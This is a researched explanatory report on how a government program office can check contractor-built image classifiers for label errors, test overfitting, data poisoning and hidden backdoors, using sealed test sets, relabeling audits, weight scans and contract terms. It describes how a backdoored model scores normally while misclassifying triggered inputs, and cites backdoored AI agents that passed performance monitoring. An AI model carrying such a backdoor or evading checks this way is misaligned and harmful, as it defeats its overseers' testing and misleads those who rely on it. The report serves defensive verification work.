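# Government-held test sets and spot-check audits for verifying contractor-delivered AI models

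## What the government receives and what could be wrong with it

Government-held test sets and spot-check audits let a public buyer check a machine-learning model that someone else built. A machine-learning model is software that learns its behavior from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In US defense purchasing, the buyer is a program office, the government team that manages the contract and accepts or rejects each delivery. The seller is a prime contractor, the company that holds the contract and answers for its subcontractors' work. The program office can keep labeled test data that the contractor never sees, have independent people check a sample of the training data, and test or scan the finished model before accepting it. The office needs these checks because it didn't see much of the work that shaped the model.

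### From labeled images to a delivered model

To build a model that recognizes objects in pictures, people first label many pictures with the answer the model should give, such as "bus", "tank" or "fuel truck". These labeled pictures are the training set. During training, a program repeatedly runs a handful of pictures through the model, compares the outputs with the labels, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far off the outputs were. It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that turn a picture into an answer, in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of rounds, the developer stops and saves the weights to a file. The model consists of that file and the code to run it. The file may hold millions of numbers, none of which can be read as a rule for recognizing fuel trucks.

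The developer measures accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set of labeled pictures not used in training. People usually label these pictures too, so a mistake repeated in both the training and test labels will not lower the score.

One company rarely does all of this. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, runs computer-vision software under a program called Maven. NGA (2024) described a labeling contract named Sequoia as its largest such effort to date. The agency awarded the contract in September 2025 to Enabled Intelligence, a five-year-old startup, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* quotes the firm's list of partners as BAE Systems,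 Vantor, Whiteboard Federal, "and others", so the labeling alone involves more than four companies.

Earlier supply chains were harder for the government to see. The Intercept (2019), citing internal emails, reported that in October 2017 Google, then working on Maven for the Pentagon, sent raw overhead images to CrowdFlower, whose crowd workers labeled them. Gizmodo added that the workers did not know they were working for Google.

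A contractor that uses public datasets or pretrained models relies on people outside the contract. A pretrained model is one that somebody else has already trained on a large general collection; the contractor then fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training on its own images. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research program called TrojAI, judge it impractical for any single organization to vet such outside material fully. In an example they relay from the security researcher Will Pearce, large public datasets are sometimes stored in pieces on many web domains, and whoever buys an expired domain controls that piece of the data.

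The program office normally receives a model, some documentation and the contractor's own test scores. It seldom observes how images are collected, what instructions labelers get or how a pretrained model is chosen. The contractor may also own the data. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) points out that companies have ready access to their training and test data, while the Department of Defense may have no right to see them. How much an office sees depends heavily on what it wrote into the contract. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) also found that the Department of the Air Force (DAF) had no standard, repeatable process for acquiring and testing AI.

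### An invented purchase

Suppose a program office buys a classifier that names the type of vehicle in an overhead image. The prime contractor hires three labeling subcontractors, who deliver 20 batches of 10,000 training images, 200,000 in all. The office holds a test set of 5,000 labeled images that no developer has seen. It also has money to relabel 2,000 (1%) of the training images.

The office has reason to fear that 100 of the 200,000 images are poisoned. Poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns. The 100 images are 0.05% of the total, but a single dishonest labeler could place them all in one batch, where they would make up 1% of it. The office does not know whether the poisoned images exist or which batch to suspect.

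Reese and colleagues cite work in which poisoning 1% of the training data planted hidden behavior in a recommendation system, and other work in which attacks that poisoned as little as 0.005% had high success rates. At that rate, an attacker would need to poison only ten images in this dataset. Those experiments used other models and data, so they do not prove that 100 images would be enough to compromise a vehicle classifier, but they make 100 a sensible number to plan for.

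### Four faults

The most ordinary fault is accidental mislabeling. A flatbed truck and a missile transporter can look much alike from above at low resolution, and a subcontractor may mislabel a whole batch by misreading the instructions. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026 with the US National Security Agency and six other agencies, explicitly treats inaccurate labeling as a quality problem rather than an intentional attack. Such errors make the model harder to train and less effective, and they also make deliberate poisoning harder to spot. If labelers get 2% of the 200,000 images wrong, the dataset contains 4,000 accidental errors, or 40 for every poisoned image the office fears.

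A model may also have been fitted to known test data, which makes its score misleadingly high. A developer who has the test images can train on them, or can build fifty versions of the model and deliver whichever scores best. The second practice is not cheating in the usual sense, but the winning score is partly due to luck and will drop on new images. TrojAI faced the same problem when it tested software that looks for backdoors. Its evaluators ran the software themselves on models that the research teams could not see, because teams with access to the test material could have intervened manually.

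Broad poisoning sabotages the whole model. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls it availability poisoning because it makes the model useless to everyone. It is the easier kind of attack to notice. NIST says that standard performance measures usually expose it, because the damage is large, and that an attacker who switches labels may have to alter a large percentage of the data. Altering 100 images in 200,000 would probably not be enough.

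A targeted backdoor requires far fewer poisoned images. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen input feature, phrase or condition, called the trigger, is present. In the vehicle example, the trigger might be a particular pattern painted on a roof, and the attacker's chosen answer might be "civilian truck". The model learns this connection from the poisoned images and everything else from the other 199,900. It then recognizes missile launchers as well as any competing product does, except that it labels a launcher with the pattern on its roof as a civilian truck.

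NIST describes two variants of poisoning that matter to an auditor. In clean-label poisoning, every altered image keeps its correct label, so a person who checks labels finds nothing wrong, though the attacker typically needs more poisoned images. Targeted poisoning without a trigger changes the model's answer on a few inputs chosen in advance. Both leave ordinary accuracy largely unchanged, so the office has much the same difficulty detecting them as it does a backdoor.

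Accidental faults and deliberate attacks are harder to separate than this list suggests. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an adversary could exploit these much like planted triggers. A vehicle classifier that labels anything parked beside a barn as a tractor has a serious fault even if everyone in the supply chain was honest.

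It is uncertain how often anyone plants a backdoor in practice. The TrojAI teams ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, but NCSC states in its guidance that adversaries are already poisoning training data. Both can be true because most poisoning is cruder than a hidden trigger. The real cases that NIST lists, including attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, involved systems that kept learning from public input. All of this is weak evidence about a private labeling chain for one military model, where an attacker would have a stronger motive and outsiders could not inspect the chain. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) treats data corruption as a possible military strategy in its own right.

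### How a backdoored model can honestly score 95%

Suppose the delivered classifier labels 4,750 of the 5,000 sealed images correctly. Its accuracy is 95%, and nobody has faked the result. Suppose it also contains the roof-pattern backdoor, with an attack success rate of 100%. This rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's chosen output, so the classifier labels every launcher with the pattern as a civilian truck.

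Overall accuracy is a weighted average. Write q for the share of images that contain the trigger and a for the model's accuracy on those images:

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × 95% + q × a

The sealed test set consists of ordinary images, and the office does not know about the pattern, so q is almost certainly zero. If q is zero, the second term vanishes and the score is 95% whatever the value of a. Even if five of the 5,000 images showed the pattern and the model got all five wrong, the score would be about 94.9%. Nobody would notice the difference, because the random choice of 5,000 test images moves a score of this size by up to 0.6 percentage points either way, 19 times out of 20.

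In the field, the adversary chooses q. It can paint the pattern on the vehicles it wants to hide, and the model's accuracy on those vehicles is zero.

Experiments show that backdoored models can perform as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a special sticker. Their backdoored networks matched the best available performance on the user's own training and validation images. The street-sign backdoor also survived retraining for another task, where the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. A contractor who starts from a tainted pretrained model may therefore deliver a backdoor without knowing it. More recently, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoored AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) completed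 ordinary tasks as often as clean ones, so monitoring their performance did not expose them.

### What the office can reach

The checks the office can run depend on what it can access. With query access, it can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs, as a customer of an online service does. With weight access, it has the model's weights, so it can inspect the model and run it as often as it likes. With data access, it has the training images and their labels, preferably with a record of which subcontractor labeled what.

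For practical purposes, weight access includes query access. Data access is separate, and it requires the office to trust that the dataset it received is the one the contractor trained on. Checksums and digital signatures help only in part because, as NCSC's guidance notes, they verify a file against its source but can't detect changes made before the file was published.

| Check | Access it needs | Faults it can reveal | What it can miss |
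|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set | Query | Fitting to known test data; broad poisoning; label errors heavy enough to lower accuracy | A backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test images |
| Relabeling audit (independent people label a sample again) | Data | Honest label errors; poisoning that changed labels | Clean-label poisoning; rare poisoning outside the sample |
| Weight analysis (a search for statistical oddities in the weights) | Weights, and usually comparable models for reference | A backdoor | Faint traces in large models |
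| Trigger inversion (a search for an input change that would activate a suspected backdoor) | Weights | A backdoor | Kinds of trigger that the search does not cover |
| Behavioral tests (inputs that testers design to provoke failures) | Query | Weak spots from label errors; a backdoor, if a tester hits on the trigger | Triggers that nobody tries |

An office that can only query the model is limited to the first and last rows of the table, and neither offers much chance of detecting a well-chosen trigger. The TrojAI program concentrated on checks of the finished model because buyers can often see little or none of the training data.

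Two numbers describe how good a check is. Its detection probability, which statisticians call power, is the chance that it raises an alarm when the fault is present. Its false alarm rate is the chance that it raises an alarm on a sound model or dataset. Both are needed to judge a check, because an office that rejected every delivery would have a detection probability of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

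The probability of detection also depends on the fault. Suppose the office raises an alarm whenever a model scores below 94% on the sealed test set. A sound model with a true accuracy of 95% will set off the alarm less than once in 1,000 tests. A model with broad poisoning that lowers its true accuracy to 90% will set it off practically every time. A backdoored model that is 95% accurate on ordinary images will set it off exactly as often as the sound model if the test set contains no trigger.

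Scans for backdoors have more trouble with false alarms. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout TrojAI, and many came from models that were bad at telling two categories apart. The evaluators tried to limit this problem by making their test models as accurate as possible, but a program office has to scan whatever model the contractor delivers. At 95% accuracy, the vehicle classifier makes 250 mistakes on the sealed test set. If many of them confuse the same two kinds of vehicle, a scanner may report a backdoor that nobody planted.

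## Securing access before the contract is signed

A sealed test, a relabeling audit and a backdoor scan each require something the contractor holds, and the contractor only has to hand over what the contract specifies. A program office can ask for more later, but by then it is negotiating with a single company that has already won the work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that the contract determines how much of the training data and labeling the government can see, and therefore how much it can verify.

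### What to write into the contract

For the vehicle classifier, the office needs seven things in writing: weights it can run, the training data with the right to inspect it, a record of who labeled each image and in which batch, file fingerprints, notice of retraining, the right to test again, and the grounds for rejecting a delivery.

Weights run only with the code that defines the model's structure, the steps that crop and scale each image, and the right versions of several software libraries. The contractor should deliver all of these with the weights and show, on the office's own computers, that the model reproduces the scores the contractor reported. Trigger inversion usually works by calculating how the model's output shifts as each pixel changes. A locked version of the model that returns only answers blocks that calculation, so it gives the office only query access. If the contractor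 compresses the model to fit a small computer on a drone, the weights change, so the office needs both the original and compressed versions.

The office needs the right to use the training data as well as a copy of it. The people who relabel a sample will often work for another company, so a license that bars the office from showing the images to third parties would stop the audit. A contractor that started from somebody else's pretrained model may not have the data used to train that model, but it should at least name the model, the version and the source of the file. The office has a legal reason to ask for these details. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Congress has barred the department, unless the secretary grants a waiver, from using or acquiring certain AI systems, including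 those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The subcontractors have to keep the labeling record while the work goes on, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterward. A code for each labeler is enough, without names. If an auditor finds a missile launcher labeled "civilian truck" in batch 7, and the error looks deliberate, the office can use the record to pull every image that the same person labeled, in any batch. Without the record, the office would have to suspect all 10,000 images in batch 7 and wouldn't know whether that person also worked on the others.

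A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one pixel or one label produces a different hash, and a good hash function makes it impractical to build another file that matches. The office should collect a hash of every image, together with its label and labeler code, before it announces which 2,000 images it will audit. A contractor that learned the selection first could correct only those 2,000. At 32 bytes each, 200,000 hashes take up just 6.4 megabytes. A hash of the weights file lets the office confirm that the model it fields is the one it tested.

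Retraining changes a model's weights, so earlier test results may no longer hold. The contractor should therefore give notice before any change to the weights, even one it considers minor, and the office should have the right to repeat any check at a price agreed in advance.

Rejection criteria are easy to forget. Suppose the contract requires 94% accuracy, and the model scores 95% but a scan reports a probable backdoor. The contractor has met the contract's only numerical requirement and can demand payment. Before signing, the office should put in writing which results count as a failure, how long the contractor has to explain an alarm, and who pays for the investigation and any replacement.

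### The department's own rules

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, contains the most specific rules. They govern operational testing, in which the government tries a system under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. For AI systems, live-fire testing must cover data poisoning.

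The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset. Developers train the model on *training datasets* and adjust its settings on *validation datasets* drawn from the same population. They share *test datasets* with government testers so that both sides measure the finished model in the same way. *Independent test datasets* share no examples with the other three, and the testers do not give them to developers. The office's 5,000 sealed images are an independent test dataset. Such a dataset must represent field conditions, include examples unlike the training data, and allow for false or misleading inputs.

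Operational test agencies and live-fire test organizations must withhold the data they reserve for independent testing. The program manager must also establish a "trusted agent" to help these organizations build and maintain the test data. The Department of Defense does not define the term in its manual or bar anyone from the role, so the program office should exclude the prime contractor, its subcontractors and anyone likely to bid on the next version. The trusted-agent requirement applies to "test datasets", a phrase used elsewhere in the manual for data that developers may see, so a contract should say "independent test datasets".

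Test organizations are also supposed to help shape the contract by working with the program manager to obtain access to the training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained parameters (its weights), the training methods, and even the developer's computing environment. This covers weights and data well, but the manual has less on tracing faults to their origin. It requires data cards, short documents that describe where data came from and how people annotated it, but does not require a code for each labeler or mention hashes.

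With the training data, code and settings, the office could also retrain the model and compare the result with the delivered one. This would help show whether the contractor really used the data it handed over. The Department of Defense notes that the same training inputs can produce different models on different runs, so the two models are unlikely to match exactly unless the contractor recorded every random choice. If the data are poisoned, the retrained model may have the backdoor too.

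The manual does not cover generative AI, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) or other advanced types of AI. The department promised to update it when testing procedures for these types of AI mature, but no update had appeared by the summer of 2026. The department's official list, *DoW Issuances*, which uses the Trump administration's preferred name, Department of War, includes changes to other manuals as late as July 10, 2026, but none to this one.

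The vehicle classifier clearly falls under the manual, but much of what the Pentagon now buys does not. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that in 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy such AI on its classified networks.

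The February 2025 guidebook is advisory and covers testing during development. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no newer edition between then and April 2026. The guidebook's advice on test data is weaker than the manual's. It describes a common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the training data for testing and giving part of that to outside testers as their independent set.

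In the vehicle example, this practice could hide the attack. A random tenth of the 200,000 images would contain, on average, ten of the 100 poisoned ones. If the attacker switched the labels on those images, the test set would list the attacker's answer as correct. A backdoored model gives that answer, so the test would count its hidden behavior as about ten successes. The government can avoid this problem by collecting and labeling the test images itself.

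The Department of Defense also writes in the guidebook that verification ensures the data are free of malicious actions such as poisoning, and it suggests using histograms and similar plots to find anomalies. This is too optimistic. Such plots can reveal a missing vehicle type or a batch with odd brightness, but 100 poisoned images that look ordinary will probably not stand out among 200,000.

Its advice on bargaining is better. It proposes that programs raise access when they first ask industry for information, and sometimes solicit bids with different levels of data sharing. The office could ask each bidder for three prices: with query access only, with weights, and with weights plus training data. The differences between the prices are what the bidder charges for more access, and testers can estimate how much time and money each level would save them. A bidder that won't sell the labeling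 record at any price may not have one.

### What Congress has ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets US defense policy. Three sections of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law on December 18, 2025, deal with the security and assessment of AI models. None gives a program office a right to a particular contractor's weights or data.

| Due | What the department must do | Section |
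|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1533 |
| June 16, 2026 | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity | 1512 |
| June 16, 2026 | Update Congress on security requirements for AI contractors | 1513 |
| August 31, 2026 | Report to Congress on its AI security practices and their gaps | 1512 |
| January 1, 2027 | Name lead organizations for its uses of AI | 1533 |
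| June 1, 2027 | Finish a standard framework for assessing AI models | 1533 |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess all major AI systems with that framework | 1533 |
| No date | Issue a security framework and bind contractors to it | 1513 |

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress ordered a policy that must address supply chain attacks and include standards for testing and auditing AI systems to protect them against corruption and unauthorized manipulation. The policy's deadline has passed, so an office drafting a contract should ask for the policy, or for a draft if the department has not finished it.

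The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary to develop a framework of security practices that covers data poisoning in the supply chain, then change the department's purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework applies to both weights and training data. However, the duty applies to companies that have an agreement with the department, and a labeling subcontractor's agreement is with the prime contractor. On a plain reading, the subcontractor is bound only if the prime contractor passes the duty down, so the office should require the prime contractor to do this.

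The assessment framework in the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) must include testing procedures and requirements for documenting how developers built a model. But only "major" existing systems have to be assessed, and a system with fewer than 500 users a year does not count as major. A vehicle classifier used by 60 imagery analysts would not have to be assessed, even if a lot depended on their work.

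As of late 2026, the department does not appear to have published the contractor framework, and it is unclear whether the assessment team exists. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how well contractors protect sensitive information. But the department has suspended CMMC's second-phase requirements, which were due on November 10, while a task force reviews the program (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). *CMMC for AI*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to finalize. An office buying a model in 2027 should not count on the new rules being ready.

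Staffing is another obstacle. By law, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer heads the assessment team. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this officer faced collaboration and workforce problems in carrying out the department's responsible-AI policy (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*). In February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

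More law may follow from the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed in October 2026. As Vincent describes it, the bill would cover companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department. These companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights and training, report any sabotage of their data or models, and confirm every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report national security incidents within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities within seven days. These duties would help an office that buys from a large AI developer, but a small company selling a vehicle classifier would probably fall below the threshold. The bill was still a proposal on October 8, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term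 ends on January 3, 2027.

The fiscal 2027 defense act was also unfinished that month. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Neither version binds contractors until both chambers agree on one text and it becomes law.

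### When the vendor offers only an interface

A commercial model that stays on the vendor's computers is the hardest purchase to check. The office can only query the model, so it must rely on the sealed test set and behavioral tests.

Both checks are weaker when the office can reach the model only through the vendor's interface instead of running it on its own computers. Running all 5,000 sealed images through the interface gives them to the vendor, which could keep them and train on them. The office can send fewer images per test, but smaller tests are less precise. With 1,000 images, chance moves a score of 95% by up to about 1.4 percentage points either way, 19 times out of 20, compared with 0.6 for the full set. The office also cannot compute the hash of a file it never receives, so it cannot confirm that the model it tested in March is the one in use in April.

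Vendors have real reasons to refuse further access. Anyone who steals an expensive model's weights can run it without paying to train it, and each additional copy has to be guarded. In section 1513, Congress tied security requirements to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. Training data may include licensed or personal material. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that contractors may also regard their synthetic data (artificially generated examples) as valuable intellectual property.

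A vendor that restricts how customers use its model has another reason not to hand over the weights, because an interface helps it enforce those restrictions. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over restrictions on military uses of its Claude models, as Vincent recounts.

A reseller may have neither the model's weights nor the data, so the office may need a separate agreement with the developer. Companies closer to the original developer of a language model generally have more information about the model, according to an attachment to a Pentagon memo of October 20, 2026, described in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

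Civilian purchasing terms offer a starting point. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued an AI clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model and suspend its use at any time. The contractor must give notice within seven days of a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or degrades performance.

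That notice is too weak for a defense office. The contractor judges whether a change is material, and seven days is long enough for the government to use an altered model without knowing it. An office should ask for advance notice of every new version and the right to keep using the old one while it tests the new one.

Testing on neutral premises can restore more of the lost access. The vendor brings the weights to a secure facility run by a third party, government testers scan them there, and only agreed results leave the building. Testers can again use weight analysis and trigger inversion, without the government receiving a copy of the model. However, the vendor may learn which scans the government uses, and the facility needs a great deal of specialized hardware for the largest models. Testers also have to compare the model's answers with those from the interface, since the vendor could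 bring a different version. Eight companies have agreed to deploy their AI on classified government networks, which might serve a similar purpose, but deployment there does not by itself give testers the right to open a model's files.

Under an escrow agreement, a neutral company holds a copy of the weights, and perhaps the training data and labeling record. It releases them if a stated event occurs, such as a serious incident or the vendor's bankruptcy. This mainly helps investigators after something has gone wrong. If the office receives a hash of the deposited files at the start, the vendor cannot later substitute a cleaner set. Escrow helps with acceptance only if the contract also lets the holder run scans before the office accepts the model.

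A vendor attestation, the cheapest and weakest compromise, is a signed statement about matters such as where the training data came from and who could alter it. A company that knowingly lies to get paid by the government risks penalties under the False Claims Act, but one that doesn't know about 100 poisoned images can honestly sign that it has found none. Attestations are more useful for facts the vendor can check, such as which subcontractors labeled the data. Harper reports that the October memo includes templates for making vendor documentation a formal part of a proposal. The templates are meant to enforce the administration's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles, but an office could use the same method to ask about data and labeling.

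The office can also ask whether another agency has already tested the model. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The assessment framework due in June 2027 must include a procedure for using other agencies' assessments. Those assessments may cover general security but not the office's particular mission.

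If the vendor rejects all of these terms, the office can consider an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone can scan it, compute its hash and keep an unchanged copy. But most such developers do not publish all their training data, so a relabeling audit is usually still impossible.

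## Building and guarding a sealed test set

Testing with a sealed test set requires only query access to the model, but it cannot expose a backdoor if none of the test images contain its trigger. For other faults, the score is most useful when the images closely match the mission and the contractor learns little about them.

### Seven steps

The office first collects images from sources the contractor does not control. For the vehicle classifier, it could fly a drone over a military training range where the type of every vehicle is known, and add images from the sensors that analysts use. It should avoid images that have ever been public, since the contractor's pretrained model may have learned from them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded research center, advises defense evaluators to vary the targets (size, color, material), the sensor, and surroundings such as weather and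 background clutter.

Next, a separate crew labels the images so that the test labels do not repeat the contractor's mistakes. Ordinary labeling errors also distort the score. With 2% of the test labels wrong, a model that is truly 95% accurate scores about 93% and fails a 94% requirement. It is therefore worth paying two people to label each image separately and an expert to settle disagreements. If each labeler independently gets 2% of the images wrong, they will agree on a wrong label for at most two images in 5,000. The real number will be higher because people tend to mislabel the same blurry images. The crew should keep those images, since the model will also receive blurry images of vehicles in the field.

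The office then removes test images that nearly duplicate training images. A hash finds only identical files, so it misses cropped or recompressed copies. A better method is to turn each image into a list of numbers that represents its visual content, compare the lists, and have a person check the closest matches. Comparing 5,000 test images with 200,000 training images takes a billion comparisons, which a computer can finish in minutes. The office should do this itself, so that the contractor never handles the test images. If 500 of the 5,000 test images have near-duplicates in the training set, and the model gets all 500 right but only 90% of the rest, it scores 91%, a point too high. An office without the training data can reduce the problem by using images taken after the contractor finished collecting, preferably of different places, because a truck that stays parked in the same spot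 for a month looks much the same in every picture.

The fourth step is to divide the images by mission condition, such as season, camera angle or resolution, because a model with high average accuracy can still have a serious weakness in one condition. For example, a model that is 97% accurate in clear weather and 77% accurate in snow has an overall accuracy of 95% if a tenth of the images show snow and the rest show clear weather.

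The office fixes the scoring rule before anyone runs the model. If the rule is a score of at least 94%, a model whose true accuracy is exactly 94% has about an even chance of passing on 5,000 images. The office could instead require the lower end of the score's 95% confidence interval to reach 94%, which would take a score of about 94.6%. (If the office repeated the test many times with new images, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy.) A model with a true accuracy of 94% would then pass only about 3% of the time, but a 95% model would fail about one time in nine. Either rule is defensible if the office writes it into the contract in advance. The rule should also cover how to score images for which the model gives no answer, and whether mistaking a missile launcher for a truck counts for more than mistaking a bus for a van.

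The office seals the set by computing a hash of the images, labels and scoring program, storing the files offline, and recording everyone who opens them. If the contractor disputes a failing score, the office can use the hash to prove that nobody changed the test after it was sealed. The office can also give the contractor a few dozen practice images in the same format, so that the contractor can fix file-reading errors without access to the real set.

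Finally, the office brings the model to the data and runs it on government computers.

### How many images

The usual formula for the size of a test set is:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the accuracy the office expects and d is the margin of error it will accept. The value of z depends on how confident the office wants to be, and is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01², or about 1,825 images.

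| Expected accuracy | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 457 | 1,825 | 7,300 |
| 90% | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 |
| 80% | 1,537 | 6,147 | 24,587 |

The office needs this many images for each condition it wants to report separately. Its 5,000 images are enough for two conditions with a margin of one point, but three would take 5,475. Dividing the images equally among five conditions gives each 1,000 images and a margin of about 1.4 points. Hard conditions need more images than easy ones. If the model is only 80% accurate in snow, the office needs 6,147 snow images for a one-point margin.

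The formula fails for very small groups. If the test set has 50 missile launchers and the model recognizes them all, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, puts the true accuracy on launchers between 93% and 100%.

The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Twenty vehicles cut from one satellite photograph share the same light, haze and camera angle, so a model that gets one wrong is more likely to get the others wrong. Statisticians account for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of images in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 5,000 images come from 250 photographs, with 20 vehicles in each, and r is 0.1. The multiplier is then 2.9, so the set gives the same precision as about 1,724 independent images, and its margin grows from 0.6 to 1.0 points. The office gains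 more precision by photographing new places on new days than by cutting more vehicles out of the photographs it has.

### From a test score to accuracy in the field

A score can describe the test images alone or a larger group that they represent. NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026), summarized in NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual margin of error, based on the spread of the results divided by √n, suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. A clear difference between two models on a benchmark is therefore not always good evidence that they differ on similar questions elsewhere.

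The vehicle classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image, so rerunning the test adds no information. If it gets 4,750 of the 5,000 images right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 95%, with no margin of error. The office cares about generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider set of images that the test images represent. The 0.6-point margin applies to this generalized accuracy. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so asking each question several times gives a more precise estimate.

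NIST also tested generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. Using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, it obtained similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, though the method relies on more assumptions. The difficulty estimates can also help find labeling errors, because an image that every good model gets wrong may be mislabeled. This check requires results from several models, and an office may have only one. On one benchmark, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers thought a question was and how hard it was for language models. Analysts may be just as bad at predicting which vehicle images will be difficult for a classifier.

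None of these statistics allow for test images that are easier or harder than those in the field, and even a slight difference can change accuracy substantially. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error could not explain these drops, because the new sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images and margins of about one point. The researchers concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet set, they recovered the original scores almost exactly.

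A contractor that reports 97% on its own test images but scores 90% on the sealed set has not necessarily cheated. To find the cause of the gap, the office can train one or two reference models on the delivered training data and run them on both sets. If they also lose about seven points, the sealed images are harder. If they lose only one, the contractor probably fitted its model to its own test images. Lincoln Laboratory recommends asking the developer to predict its score before the test and treating a large gap as a sign of overfitting. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the office still needs a reference model to distinguish overfitting from harder images.

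### Running the model on government machines

Lincoln Laboratory describes two ways to score a model without revealing the correct answers. The evaluator can send the contractor unlabeled images and score the labels it returns, or it can require delivery of the model and run the test itself. The office should insist on the second, because the first gives the contractor the images, and it could have people label them by hand.

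In TrojAI, research teams submitted backdoor detectors, and the sealed test items were AI models, but much the same system would work for a vehicle classifier and sealed images. According to Reese and colleagues, each team packed its software and the libraries it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on different computers, and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's test machine accepted no incoming connections. It checked for new files about every ten minutes and copied each container into a virtual machine, an isolated simulated computer with its own processor cores, memory and graphics chip. The system disconnected the virtual machine from the internet while the software ran, then copied out the results.

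NIST did not inspect the containers, but it required each team to name a contact at its institution in case something unusual happened. Teams could debug their software on separate virtual machines that held a small part of the public training data. They had to wait between submissions. NIST ran official submissions on both the public training set and the sealed test set to measure how far each detector had overfitted.

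A defense office cannot use Google Drive for a classified model, but the contractor could deliver an encrypted disk. The office should be more careful about what it sends back. The TrojAI system returned logs and plots to the team that submitted the software. A dishonest contractor could write software that hides pieces of the sealed images in a log, and cutting the internet connection would not stop this if the office then sent the log back. For an official run, the contractor should receive only the result specified in the contract. It can have full logs from runs on the practice images.

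NIST has long tested face recognition products in a similar way, so commercial developers are used to the arrangement. Companies submit compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that the companies do not receive.

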